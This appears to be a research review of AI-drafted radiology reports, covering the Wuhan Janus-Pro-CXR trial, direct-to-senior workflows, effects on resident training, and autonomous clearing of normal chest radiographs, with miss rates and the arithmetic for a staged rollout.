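**Marking uncertain sentences.** A draft could mark the statements the model is least sure about, so that the reviewer checks those first. There seems to be no trial of this in drafted reports. Rajpurkar's finding that uncertain AI advice made clinicians perform worse suggests that some doubtful sentences would be better left out than marked. Marking could also lead a reviewer to trust every unmarked sentence, including "no pneumothorax" from a model that confidently missed a small one.

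**Proofreading software.** A language model can check a finished report for contradictions, such as a finding described on the left in one section and on the right in the impression. Real errors are rare, so many of its alerts are false alarms. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three designs on 1,000 reports of radiographs, ultrasound, CT and MRI that no physician had marked as wrong. The simplest design flagged 192 reports to find about 12 real errors, or 15 false alarms per error. The best design extracted the findings and impression from each report, listed possible errors, and rechecked each one before raising an alert. It flagged 88 reports to find about 14 real errors, or roughly five false alarms per error, and cost $5.57 in computing per 1,000 reports.

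Proofreading software is cheap enough to run on every report, but it checks only the text. If the draft omits a pneumothorax from both the findings and the impression, the report is consistent and the software will not flag the error. Catching it would require a second model that reads the image, like the one in the Dutch double-reading study. That model should come from a different developer, because two versions of one model are likely to miss the same things.

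Acosta and colleagues showed that planting errors in drafts is easy. Doing it in routine work would measure the catch rate, c in the formula, which is the number the safety argument depends on most. The reporting software would have to block sign-off until the planted error was gone, so that none could reach a patient. If one draft in 200 carried a planted error, a department would need 20,000 drafts to collect 100 of them, which would take about nine months at the pace of Northwestern's study. Even then, a measured catch rate of 80% would be uncertain by about eight points either way. No one seems to have published a trial of this in live reporting.

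Radiologists can't easily tell from experience what share of an AI's errors they catch. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, they described learning where an AI tends to go wrong and rechecking those findings more carefully. That works for common errors, but some errors are too rare to learn from. Northwestern's pneumothorax search, for example, missed an urgent case only about once in 11,000 radiographs.

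Tracking how often radiologists sign a draft without changing it is a safeguard that takes almost no extra work, because the reporting software already records this. The raw rate is hard to interpret because people differ in how much they care about wording. In a study by Pellegrini and colleagues, three radiologists using the same type-ahead tool accepted 68%, 66% and 41% of its suggestions. It is more informative to compare radiologists with their own past rates and to count normal and abnormal radiographs separately. Models are much less reliable on abnormal radiographs, so a rising share of unedited drafts there is more worrying.

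The share of drafts a department signs unchanged also shouldn't exceed the share that blinded graders would leave unchanged. If graders would leave 65% unchanged and the department signs 85% unchanged, then at least 20% of its reports probably went out with something a careful grader would have corrected. To find out whether those corrections matter, the department can have a radiologist who hasn't seen the drafts reread a random sample of the images behind the unedited reports.

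## Can AI drafts go straight to the senior physician?

A department with junior physicians can have them correct the AI draft first or send it straight to the senior physician. A trial led from Wuhan tested drafts that juniors edit. Nobody seems to have published a trial of the direct-to-senior workflow, so the case for it relies on indirect evidence from the Wuhan trial, audits of juniors' drafts, and some arithmetic about who catches which errors.

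### The Wuhan-led trial

Bai and colleagues published their trial in *Nature Communications* in May 2026. They built their model, Janus-Pro-CXR, by retraining an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, first on about 384,000 images from two public collections and then on 11,156 from 27 Chinese hospitals. The model is small, with one billion parameters, and writes a report in one to two seconds on a laptop with a consumer graphics card.

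The trial enrolled 296 patients at three hospitals, in Wuhan, Zhengzhou and Luoyang. Bai and colleagues randomly assigned 20 residents with one to three years' experience to work with or without AI drafts. One resident from each group independently reported each patient's radiograph, and a senior radiologist reviewed and revised both reports before releasing the final one. Five radiologists with 8 to 15 years' experience graded the residents' reports.

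| | Residents without AI | Residents with AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Report quality (1 to 5, higher is better) | 4.12 | 4.36 |
| Agreement score (1 to 5, higher is better) | 4.14 | 4.30 |
| Average time per report | 147.6 s | 120.6 s |
| Average time with three or more findings | 197.6 s | 165.1 s |
| Patients diagnosed with pneumonia | 36.1% | 52.4% |

The differences in quality, agreement and time were statistically significant, but the quality gain was modest. *From Bench to Bedside* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint on the same system, defines a 4 as a correct diagnosis with small imprecisions and a 5 as a flawless report, so both groups' reports were mostly sound.

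The graders also had to pick the better of the two residents' reports for each patient, with no ties allowed. A majority chose the AI-assisted report in 54.3% of cases, a share that would have been much higher if the drafts had improved nearly every report. The scores also varied less with AI (a standard deviation of 0.50, against 0.80 without), so the drafts probably improved a minority of weak reports and made little difference to the rest. That is still useful, because weak reports are the most dangerous to patients.

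The agreement score is harder to interpret. It reverses the usual RADPEER order, so a higher score means closer agreement, but the preprint's version of the scale gives a harmless discrepancy a 2 and an understandable miss that matters to the patient a 3. The average could therefore rise while the errors became more serious. The reference reports also seem to be the ones that seniors released after seeing both residents' drafts. A senior who kept the AI-assisted wording would have raised that draft's agreement score whether or not the wording was right.

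The residents' time ran from opening the image to finishing the report, so it includes the time spent looking at the image. They saved 27 seconds per report, or 18.3%. Bai and colleagues calculate that this would save 90 minutes a day for a radiologist who reads 200 chest radiographs.

Each resident worked either with or without AI, and with only ten in each group, some of the difference could come from one group having faster or better residents. The preprint is somewhat reassuring because it reports nearly the same gains in quality and time, from 297 patients and only six radiologists. It has a different trial registration number, but the hospitals are the same, and the results may overlap.

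### More pneumonia, or more reports of pneumonia?

The two groups read the same 296 radiographs, yet residents with AI drafts diagnosed pneumonia in about 155 patients and residents without them in about 107. Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to confidence. Residents with a draft turned vague statements, such as "possible bilateral bronchitis", into definite ones.

Over-calling pneumonia would produce the same numbers, and the preprint gives some evidence of it. Its table of patient characteristics lists pneumonia in 129 of the 297 patients. By its percentages, residents diagnosed pneumonia in about 164 patients with AI and about 108 without. If the 129 come from the seniors' final reports, which seems likely, the unaided residents missed at least 21 cases and the assisted residents reported at least 35 that the seniors did not accept, so the AI corrected under-diagnosis but introduced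 a larger amount of over-diagnosis.

The preprint has an example of this. One resident, working without AI, described a patient's lungs as clear. The AI draft reported bronchitis "with minor inflammatory changes in both lungs", and the resident who received it kept that conclusion word for word. The senior's final report includes the bronchitis but not the inflammatory changes. Bai and colleagues rightly present the case as an improvement in accuracy, but the assisted resident also passed on a finding that the senior left out.

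The loss of hedging is also a problem when AI drafts go straight to the senior physician. When a resident writes "possible", the senior knows to look harder at that finding. If every finding in an AI draft is worded with the same certainty, the senior doesn't get that cue unless the developers build one in.

### The patients and the questions left out

The trial's patients were in some respects easier for an AI than a hospital's usual mix. All had a suspected chest disease, complete clinical records and a single frontal radiograph of good quality, and none had an earlier chest radiograph for comparison. These entry criteria excluded follow-up examinations and probably most patients too ill to stand for a proper frontal view.

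Bai and colleagues tested some of the missing situations separately. In 50 further patients with both a frontal and a side view, the residents with AI again scored higher and took about 33 seconds less. For patients with earlier radiographs, they ran only a retrospective test of 50 cases, in which the AI's own reports averaged 3.19 out of 5 for quality.

In other respects the sample was harder than usual because, according to the preprint, the researchers deliberately cut the share of radiographs with no findings from about half to 30%. AI drafts are more often right for normal chests, so a routine worklist could give larger time savings than the trial did.

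The trial measured the quality of the residents' drafts, not the signed reports. Each senior had both drafts, so it is unknown whether the signed reports would have been better or worse with only the AI-assisted one. The trial also did not measure how long the seniors took. Bai and colleagues suggest that clearer drafts may speed up the seniors' review, but the extra pneumonia diagnoses could just as easily slow it down.

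The paper leaves the direct-to-senior workflow to future research and states that the model "can only serve as an auxiliary tool" for now, but its conclusion describes a system that has gone from auxiliary tool to "digital colleague". The data support the more cautious description. A majority of graders preferred the AI's unedited report to the unaided resident's in 30.4% of cases. In a retrospective set of 300 cases, the AI's report was preferred to the one a senior had already signed in 15.3%.

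This is the trial's most relevant result for a hospital that wants to send AI drafts straight to seniors, because with this model the seniors would usually receive a worse draft than before. The result may not hold for other models, since AIRead's unedited reports did better than the radiologists' in the Seoul comparison, and those radiologists were more experienced than most of the Wuhan residents.

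### The nearest tests so far

No study published since the Wuhan trial seems to have compared AI drafts with juniors' drafts as starting points for senior physicians. The Singapore study comes closest, because its eight board-certified radiologists, with 9 to 24 years' experience, worked directly from AI output. They were much faster than when they reported the same radiographs from scratch.

The radiologists' edits are more informative than their speed. Sridharan's team found that they removed at least one AI finding from 492 of the 1,054 radiographs (46.7%) and added a finding that the AI had not flagged to only 33 (3.1%). One explanation is that the detection software was set to flag too much and rarely missed anything. Another is that experienced radiologists readily delete findings they disagree with but seldom look for ones the software missed. The study had no CT scans or other independent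 reference to distinguish between these explanations. It also included no junior physicians, so it compared starting from an AI draft with starting from scratch.

For cone-beam CT, a 3D scan that dentists use, *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) describes a study in which novice, intermediate and senior radiologists each edited the AI's drafts, so one arm had seniors working directly from AI drafts. But the comparison group was radiologists of the same rank writing reports by hand, so this study also didn't compare an AI draft with a junior's draft.

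Hospitals may be moving faster than the research. At Peking University Third Hospital, an AI that the radiology department developed with United Imaging Intelligence writes the first draft of spine MRI reports. *袁慧书：脊柱“一扫多查”，让AI成为影像医生得力助手* (张, 2026), an interview with Yuan Huishu, a chief physician in the department, reports that the hospital does nearly 300 of these examinations a day. Before the AI arrived, a report took five to ten minutes from the first physician's draft to approval. Yuan says the AI has made report writing 56% more efficient, and she stresses that a radiologist must review and confirm every result. She doesn't say whether that radiologist is junior or senior. If a senior does this alone, the hospital already sends AI drafts straight to senior physicians.

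### Following 1,000 reports

If a hospital removes the junior physician, it saves that person's labour, but one fewer physician looks at the image. Whether more errors reach patients depends on how often the AI drafts are wrong and what share of those errors the senior physician catches.

Suppose, for illustration, that juniors draft 1,000 reports and 80 contain an error that matters. If the senior physician catches 75% of those errors, 20 remain in the signed reports. If AI drafts the reports instead and 100 contain such an error, the senior would have to catch 80% to leave the same 20. If the senior caught only 60%, 40 would remain.

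An AI that makes E errors per 1,000 drafts is as safe as the juniors in this example only if the senior catches at least a fraction 1 − 20/E of those errors.

| Errors per 1,000 AI drafts | Catch rate needed to leave 20 | Errors left if the senior catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 20 |
| 80 | 75% | 32 |
| 100 | 80% | 40 |
| 150 | 87% | 60 |
| 200 | 90% | 80 |

The table shows how quickly the senior's margin shrinks as the model gets weaker. It also shows that, with a good enough model, sending drafts directly to the senior could be as safe as the old workflow even if the senior became less careful. For simplicity, it ignores cases where the senior introduces an error into a correct draft.

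The 8% for juniors is plausible. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, the audit of overnight scans in Nottingham, consultants found a discrepancy that could have changed treatment in 5.6% of reports. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* gives 6% for 1,250 CT scans that trainees reported and consultants finalised. Both audits count only errors that consultants noticed. If consultants notice three in four errors, the true rates were about 7.5% and 8%, and 19 or 20 errors per 1,000 reports went uncorrected. Both audits cover CT or MRI, and juniors' error rates on chest radiographs may differ.

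The gap between 8% and 10% is realistic for a strong model. In one large graded comparison that Huang, Zhu and Ni review, AI reports missed findings only slightly more often than radiologists' reports. The gap is probably wider for Janus-Pro-CXR, whose reports usually lost to those of second-year residents and their peers.

Nobody has measured how often seniors catch errors in AI or resident drafts in routine work. Automation bias could lower the rate for AI drafts. Seniors also know which juniors tend to miss fractures, and can ask them what they saw. On the other hand, seniors already have to look for omissions. Of the 56 potentially treatment-changing discrepancies in Nottingham, 45 were findings that the resident's report did not mention. Consultants there deal with fluent but incomplete drafts every morning, and a two-year follow-up of the patients with discrepant reports identified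 no documented harm. The audit attributes this to the consultants' prompt review, a step that the direct-to-senior workflow keeps.

Having the junior correct the AI draft before the senior sees it adds another chance to catch an error. With the same invented figures, 100 of 1,000 AI drafts are wrong, the junior fixes half, and the senior catches 75% of the rest, leaving about 12 errors. But if the senior relaxes because both a machine and a colleague seem to have checked the report, and the catch rate drops to 60%, 20 errors remain. The hospital would then be no safer than before the AI and would only save some of the junior's time.

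### Whose hours the hospital saves

The strongest argument for sending AI drafts straight to the senior physician is the time it saves residents. At the Wuhan trial's pace, residents without AI need about 41 hours to draft 1,000 reports. Giving them AI drafts saves about 7.5 of those hours, while sending the drafts straight to the senior saves all 41.

Skipping the junior gives the senior more work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a senior needs 60 seconds to check a junior's draft and 90 to check an AI's, because no one else has looked at the image. That adds about eight hours of senior time per 1,000 reports. A hospital that is short of juniors might gladly accept this to save 41 hours of junior time.

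If seniors are the bottleneck, sending them AI drafts directly can reduce the number of radiographs a department reports. In an eight-hour day, a senior who takes 60 seconds to check each junior's draft can sign 480 reports, while one who takes 90 seconds to check each AI draft can sign 320. The department would save a great deal of labour but report a third fewer radiographs. Seniors are usually the scarcer group because they take many years to train. The workflow makes sense for such a department only if checking an AI draft takes a senior no longer than checking a junior's.

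In many Chinese departments, most drafters are attending physicians, as in the Shanghai study, while those in the Wuhan trial were residents in their first years. A hospital that replaces experienced drafters with AI therefore loses more than the Wuhan comparison suggests.

A trial could settle much of this by randomly sending each examination either through a junior or straight from the AI to the senior, timing the senior, and having independent radiologists reread the signed reports. It would have to be much larger than the Wuhan trial. It would need roughly 1,140 reports by each route to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20 and 40 errors per 1,000 reports. With 296 by each route, researchers would expect about six errors on one route and twelve on the other, a difference that chance could easily produce.

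### What juniors learn by drafting

Residents learn to read scans largely by committing to an opinion in a draft and then seeing what a senior changes. If the AI writes the draft instead, nobody in the department learns from the senior's corrections.

*Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (Verdone, Cardall et al., 2025) examined those corrections by using GPT-4o to compare 5,000 breast imaging drafts by residents with the attendings' final versions. The most common problems were unclear descriptions (35%), inconsistent terminology (32%) and omitted key findings (28%). These shares are rough because GPT-4o tallied them from its own summaries of the differences.

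Software can improve a report's wording without looking at the image. In *Exploring the Role of AI in Enhancing Nuclear Medicine Report Impressions*, ChatGPT-4o wrote impressions for PET/CT scans, which combine CT with a map of how active the tissues are, using only the text of the report. Its impressions were about as correct as the trainees' and more complete. A hospital could have the junior physician read the image and the AI phrase the report, which would keep the second look at the image and save some labour. Finding the omissions in the drafts that Verdone and colleagues studied still requires a person, or a different model, to look at the scan.

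Verdone and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a tutor, because attendings have less and less time to explain their corrections. Four attendings and four residents reviewed 100 pairs of drafts and final reports. The model agreed with the majority of the attendings in 90.5% of cases about whether the resident had omitted or added an important finding, and the readers rated its feedback helpful 87% of the time. *Evaluation of radiology residents' reporting skills using large language models* (Atsukawa, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2025) used a similar comparison to follow nine first-year residents over 7,376 reports. Both methods need a draft that the resident wrote, so a hospital that sends AI drafts straight to its senior physicians can't use them.

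Drafting with AI poses its own risk to training, because a resident who edits a finished text may never form an independent opinion. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight residents score lung damage from COVID-19 on 150 chest radiographs with no AI, with AI on request and with AI built into their reading software. An experiment of this size can show how residents perform with the tool, but not whether they would read better or worse without it after several years of use.

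Training programmes will have to decide before that evidence exists. Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues (2025), most of them British trainees and fellows, ask in *Radiology AI training and assessment* whether trainees will still see enough radiographs, and whether the ones they see will distort their idea of what is normal. One option they discuss is to reserve some radiographs for teaching without AI, though those patients would then get only a human reading. Another is to show the AI's output only to radiologists who already report independently, so that trainees write their own reports without it.

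That last option combines well with sending AI drafts to seniors. The senior would receive the AI's draft and a report that a junior wrote without seeing it, much as the Wuhan seniors received two drafts for each patient. The image would be read twice, separately, before the senior reads it, but the junior would save no time.

There is a case for dropping some of the training. The same group suggests that AI support might let trainees take on overnight duties earlier, and that reporting radiographs may matter less to radiologists' work as the technology improves. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, agrees that radiologists have little reason to keep doing repetitive tasks that AI can do reliably, but argues that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to notice the AI's mistakes. The direct-to-senior workflow relies completely on that ability,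 which today's seniors acquired by drafting reports. Specialist training in the UK takes about five years, so a hospital that stopped teaching juniors to draft would not see the full effect until those juniors were due to start signing reports.

Teaching cases could replace some of the lost practice. Imaging Technology News' *Study Shows AI Tool Can Help Identify Training Gaps for Radiology Residents* (2026) describes a system that tracked which diseases each resident saw every day and supplied cases to fill the gaps. This would help with rare conditions, which a resident might not see for months on an ordinary worklist.

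A hospital trying the direct-to-senior workflow could also keep its juniors drafting reports for a random fifth of examinations, without seeing the AI's text. For every 1,000 radiographs, they would still write 200 reports, and the department would save about 33 of the 41 hours. If the senior signed the AI's draft before opening the junior's report, any finding that only the junior had noticed might be one that the AI omitted and the senior missed. The senior could correct the signed report within minutes, and the department would have a running count of errors missed under the new workflow.

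## Which reports could AI issue without a physician?

In the direct-to-senior workflow, one physician still looks at every image, and autonomous reporting removes that physician. Nearly all the evidence for it concerns high-confidence normals, the chest radiographs that an AI rates so likely to be normal that a hospital could report them without a physician reading them. Each report can be a stock sentence stating that the chest is normal, so the hard part is keeping radiographs of ill patients out of this group.

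### Choosing a threshold

Many of these tools score an image for each abnormality on a list. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, ran Lunit's chest software, which scores ten abnormalities from 0 to 100, on 1,670 radiographs from two Dutch hospitals. If the highest of the ten scores fell below a threshold, the AI would clear the radiograph, meaning it would report it as normal without a radiologist reading it. Otherwise a radiologist would read it.

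Three chest radiologists sorted the same radiographs into five groups. The table shows how many from each group the AI would have cleared at a strict threshold and at the vendor's default threshold, which the vendor designed to find disease rather than to clear healthy people.

| Radiologists' judgement | All radiographs | Cleared, strict threshold | Cleared, default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
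| Normal | 479 | 254 | 442 |
| Clinically irrelevant finding | 332 | 45 | 202 |
| Clinically relevant, such as an enlarged heart | 339 | 11 | 81 |
| Urgent, such as a consolidation | 501 | 4 | 28 |
| Critical, such as a pneumothorax | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,670 | 314 | 753 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the default more than doubles the work removed, from 15% of the hospitals' chest radiographs to 36%. But the added radiographs were much more likely to have a relevant or urgent finding: 94 of 439 (21%) did, compared with 15 of the 314 (about 5%) that the AI cleared at the strict threshold.

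Even at the strict threshold, the software missed a mass at the root of the left lung, which a CT scan confirmed. Lunit's list of findings includes widening of the central part of the chest, but the software is designed to detect it only in the upper part, and Schalekamp and colleagues suspect that this explains the miss. A hospital therefore needs to know which abnormalities a clearing tool isn't designed to detect, because they may not raise any score.

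### One normal report in thirteen

The Lithuanian company Oxipit built ChestLink to issue reports without a physician. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested it on radiographs of 1,529 patients from four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Chest radiologists judged 1,100 abnormal and 429 normal. ChestLink cleared 120 of the normal radiographs, or 7.8% of all the radiographs, and flagged 1,090 of the abnormal ones, a sensitivity of 99.1%.

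ChestLink would have issued 130 normal reports, including ten for abnormal radiographs that it failed to flag. By the radiologists' standard, one in 13 of those reports would have been wrong, a higher rate than the one in a hundred that a reader might infer from that sensitivity.

The ten misses were mostly harmless. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023) describes nine as abnormal but unremarkable, with findings such as an extra rib in the neck or slight wear of the spine. The tenth was a faint pneumonia in a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness. The hospital had also reported that radiograph as normal, but a CT scan five hours later showed the pneumonia. So one autonomous report in 130 would have missed a clinically important finding, though with so few reports the true rate could be as high as about 4%.

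By the same standard, the radiologists' original reports missed 299 abnormal radiographs, 39 of them critical. Even if the radiologists had reported every normal radiograph correctly, 41% of their "normal" reports would have been wrong, compared with 8% of ChestLink's. The comparison favors ChestLink because it could skip any uncertain case, and it skipped more than nine in ten, while the radiologists had to report every radiograph. Radiologists also leave out trivial findings on purpose.

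### How far can the threshold move?

A year later the same group tested a different commercial tool at several thresholds. In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues used radiographs of 1,961 patients and counted a radiograph with only trivial findings as unremarkable. By that definition, 730 radiographs were unremarkable and the AI could safely clear them, while 1,231 were remarkable and it should not. The last three columns below are calculated from their figures.

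| Sensitivity setting | Unremarkable radiographs cleared | Remarkable radiographs cleared by mistake | Share of all radiographs cleared | Wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | About 1 | 9% | About 1 in 180 |
| 99.0% | 344 | About 12 | 18% | About 1 in 30 |
| 98.0% | 385 | About 25 | 21% | About 1 in 16 |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears another 165 unremarkable radiographs but adds about 11 misses, or one for every 15 cleared. Lowering it further to 98.0% clears only 41 more and adds about 12 misses, or one for roughly every three cleared. The finding that AI could report more than 20% of all chest radiographs, which drew attention, depends on the 98.0% setting.

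At that setting the AI cleared the radiograph of a 67-year-old woman whose tumour resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist had reported it and referred her for a CT scan. At the 99.0% setting, the AI would have left the radiograph for a radiologist.

The AI's misses were also more serious than the radiologists'. Plesner and colleagues set the AI to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports, 87.2%, so each missed 158 remarkable radiographs. A chest radiologist then graded the misses without knowing whose they were, and rated 27 of the AI's misses critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists'. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner suggests that radiologists do better because they read the image with the patient's situation in mind. The AI had to reach a sensitivity of 95.4% before its critical misses were as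 rare as the radiologists'. An AI that only matches radiologists' sensitivity is therefore not safe enough to replace them, and Plesner wants a prospective trial before hospitals adopt any of these thresholds widely.

### Larger studies with a weaker reference

The largest studies compare the AI with the original reports, which a language program sorts into normal and abnormal. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British test of ChestLink that used this method on 82,761 reports. Clinicians had reported 37,048 of the radiographs as normal, and ChestLink also called 9,821 of those normal. It called another 426 radiographs normal that clinicians had reported as abnormal, and 15 of these disagreements were clinically significant, or about one in 700 of the reports ChestLink would have issued.

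Aditya Kale, a radiologist at University Hospital Birmingham, led a similar study there with about 140,000 suitable radiographs. He told the vendor, Oxipit, in *Dr. Aditya Kale* that disagreements fell from 4% to 1% after a consultant reviewed them, which means many of the software's apparent errors were not errors. He estimated that ChestLink would cut the workload by 10.5%.

The strongest British evidence is a silent trial on live cases at five NHS sites over 12 months. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran Annalise's chest software on 63,083 adult radiographs, and it classified 12,422 (20%) as normal. For about 750 of those, the radiologist's report seemed to record an abnormality, but 412 of these disagreements were caused by the program that sorted the reports. Among the remaining disagreements, expert reviewers found 31 clinically significant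 misses, most of them subtle or overlapping lesions.

Storey and colleagues put the miss rate at 0.05%, or 31 of 63,083 radiographs, but a radiologist would still have read four-fifths of those radiographs. Among the 12,422 that the AI would have reported alone, the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400. At these rates, the 7.9 million chest radiographs that Smith (2023) gives for the NHS in a single year would result in about 1.6 million reports without a physician and about 3,900 clinically significant misses. The radiologists had described all of the findings that the AI missed in the study, so its misses would be in addition to their own.

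| Study | Who decided what was abnormal | Reports AI would issue | Misses that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, 2023 | Panel of chest radiologists | 130 of 1,529 | 1 (critical) |
| Schalekamp and colleagues, strict threshold | Panel of chest radiologists | 314 of 1,670 | 15 (relevant or urgent) |
| AuntMinnie, British ChestLink study | Original reports | About 10,200 of 82,761 | 15 (clinically significant) |
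| Storey and colleagues | Original reports | 12,422 of 63,083 | 31 (clinically significant) |

The two British error rates are much lower than those from the studies with panels, but they are probably underestimates because they leave out anything the radiologist also missed. Either British study would have counted the AI's reading of the Danish patient's pneumonia as correct.

Other tools clear a similar share. Smith, who works for the developer behold.ai, reports about 20% for the company's software at NHS hospitals, and *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (2022) reports 17.7% of 9,579 radiographs in Finnish primary care. At an American outpatient chain, a Siemens Healthineers tool cleared about 21% of radiographs from over 14,000 patients, according to Radiology Business' *AI shows potential to reduce radiologists’ chest X-ray workload*.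 The tool missed significant findings in 0.06% of all cases, or again about one in 350 of the radiographs it cleared. The Siemens researchers still intend a radiologist to review every case.

### Whose radiographs are they?

The reliability of an autonomous normal report depends on the patients as much as on the software. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* includes a study of 1.3 million radiographs from visa screening in the United Arab Emirates. The AI missed 3.8% of the abnormal radiographs, four times the share that ChestLink missed in Denmark. Yet only about one in 1,250 of its normal reports would have been wrong, compared with one in 13 for ChestLink, mainly because only 1.5% of the visa applicants had an abnormal radiograph, while 72% of the Danish patients did.

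An AI can also miss many abnormal radiographs even when few of its normal reports are wrong. In an Indian study from the same review, the AI cleared 99.8% of about a million radiographs. Only one in 1,000 of those it cleared was abnormal, but it missed a third of all the abnormal ones. Since 0.3% of the radiographs were abnormal, a program that called every chest normal would have been wrong only three times in 1,000. A hospital needs to know both what share of the AI's normal reports are wrong and what share of abnormal radiographs the AI clears.

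Moscow has run the largest live test, in which AI cleared 54.8% of 575,549 preventive examinations. Vasilev reports clinically significant discrepancies in 0.05% of cases, and the review gives a cost saving of 43.7% over five months. Vasilev is also the review's first author. The review's table lists no false alarms for the Moscow AI, which would mean that 45% of people attending preventive check-ups had an abnormal chest. The review itself gives a usual range of 1% to 20%, so its pooled figures and its claim that the technology is ready for clinical practice need caution. It also rates the certainty of its own evidence as low.

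The Moscow group proposes having two independent AI systems read each radiograph, with the final decision favouring the patient. This safeguard still saves 40.4% of the cost, but it will help less with very faint lesions, which both systems may miss.

### Where AI already reports alone

The clearest routine use is in Lithuania. Kaunas City Polyclinic uses ChestLink for the preventive check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. At Šeškinės Poliklinika, a public clinic with more than 2,700 chest radiographs a month, the AI reports up to 80% of the routine healthy ones, according to Oxipit's *Knowledge hub*. In Denmark it cleared only 28% of normal radiographs. A healthier group of patients or a looser threshold could explain the difference. Neither clinic seems to have published how many of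 its autonomous reports were wrong, which is the result other hospitals most need.

Other hospitals have the software but still rely on a physician. Leiden University Medical Centre began working with Oxipit in 2018 on complete automated reports, found this premature because the AI lacked clinical context, and turned to sorting normal radiographs from abnormal ones. Its tests on about 20,000 radiographs suggest that Oxipit's ChestLink could report 15% to 20% of them. But Oxipit notes in its case study that Leiden has not switched to autonomous reporting, because a physician currently has to validate the result before it goes out. ChestLink has had European approval since 2022, but that alone was not enough for Leiden to issue reports without a physician.

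Norway's Vestre Viken health trust announced a ChestLink pilot in 2025. In Britain, Queen Victoria Hospital (2026) introduced Harrison.ai's chest tool in August, but only to support clinicians and prioritise the worklist. The Annalise products, one of which the NHS silent trial tested, now carry the Harrison.ai brand.

Breast screening may soon overtake chest radiography in autonomous reporting. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced European approval for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. More than half of Germany's organised screening programme already uses Vara's products. The appeal, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, is that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal and European programmes pay for two readings of each. The approval is too recent for there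 to be results from routine autonomous use.

### Why clearing a fifth of the radiographs saves less than a fifth of the time

The share of reading time AI saves is smaller than the share of radiographs it clears, because normal radiographs take less time to read than abnormal ones and AI usually clears the easiest normals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radiologist spends 15 seconds on each radiograph the AI would clear and an average of 60 seconds on each of the rest. If the AI clears 200 of 1,000 radiographs, the radiologist saves 50 minutes out of about 14 hours, so clearing 20% of the radiographs saves 6% of the time. Schalekamp and colleagues make the same point about their own 15% estimate, though they still expect a substantial saving where volumes are high.

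Templates already save much of the work of writing a normal report. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists took almost the same time over normal radiographs with and without AI help, because hospital systems start from a normal template that needs few edits. Leiden's figures suggest a larger saving: it allows three to four minutes per radiograph and handles 80 to 100 a day, so having AI clear 15% to 20% of them would save about 35 to 80 minutes a day. The true saving is probably smaller, because three to four minutes is the time for an average radiograph and normal ones take less.

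Patients may gain more than radiologists do. A radiograph that would have waited days for a reader could have a report within minutes, and Leiden expects some patients to have their results before they leave the department. Vestre Viken had a similar experience with software that detects fractures. *Five Years That Transformed Patient Flow*, from the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research, lists smoother patient flow among the main benefits after five years, but not time saved in radiology.

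### Widening the AI's authority in stages

A hospital can let the AI take over normal radiographs gradually. It could first run the software on a year or two of its own past radiographs to see what share the software would clear, as Oxipit does with new customers. It could then run a silent trial on live cases, which Kale wants in Birmingham before any active use.

If the silent trial goes well, the AI could start issuing reports while a radiologist rereads every radiograph it cleared, ideally the same day, so that the hospital can call a patient back. In the last stage, the radiologist would reread only a random sample. Utah's pilot of AI prescribing follows this pattern, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the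 next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

A hundred patients would prove very little about a chest radiograph, because serious misses are so rare. If the AI's true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n cleared radiographs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If AI misses a finding in a proportion p of the radiographs it clears, the chance of seeing no misses in n cleared radiographs falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. A hospital that finds no misses in 3,000 cleared radiographs can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%. With no misses in 100, it could be equally confident only that the rate is below about 3%.

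All 3,000 radiographs must be ones the AI cleared. If it clears 20% of the worklist, the hospital needs 15,000 examinations to collect them. At ChestLink's rate in Copenhagen, it needs about 35,000. Leiden, with some 23,000 chest radiographs a year, would need eight to ten months.

A single miss raises the requirement to about 4,700 cleared radiographs for the same 0.1% bound. Today's tools would probably fail the test, since 3,000 cleared radiographs would contain seven or eight clinically significant misses at the rate in the NHS silent trial. The hospital could then tighten the threshold, limit autonomous reporting to healthier patients, or openly accept a higher miss rate.

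The proof also depends on how well radiologists reread the cleared radiographs. If they notice three-quarters of the misses, finding none in 3,000 shows only that the rate is below 0.13%. Two independent readers would help, and so would a search for patients who had a CT scan soon after the AI cleared them, as the Danish man with pneumonia did. The hospital should also mix the cleared radiographs, unmarked, into the ordinary worklist to limit automation bias.

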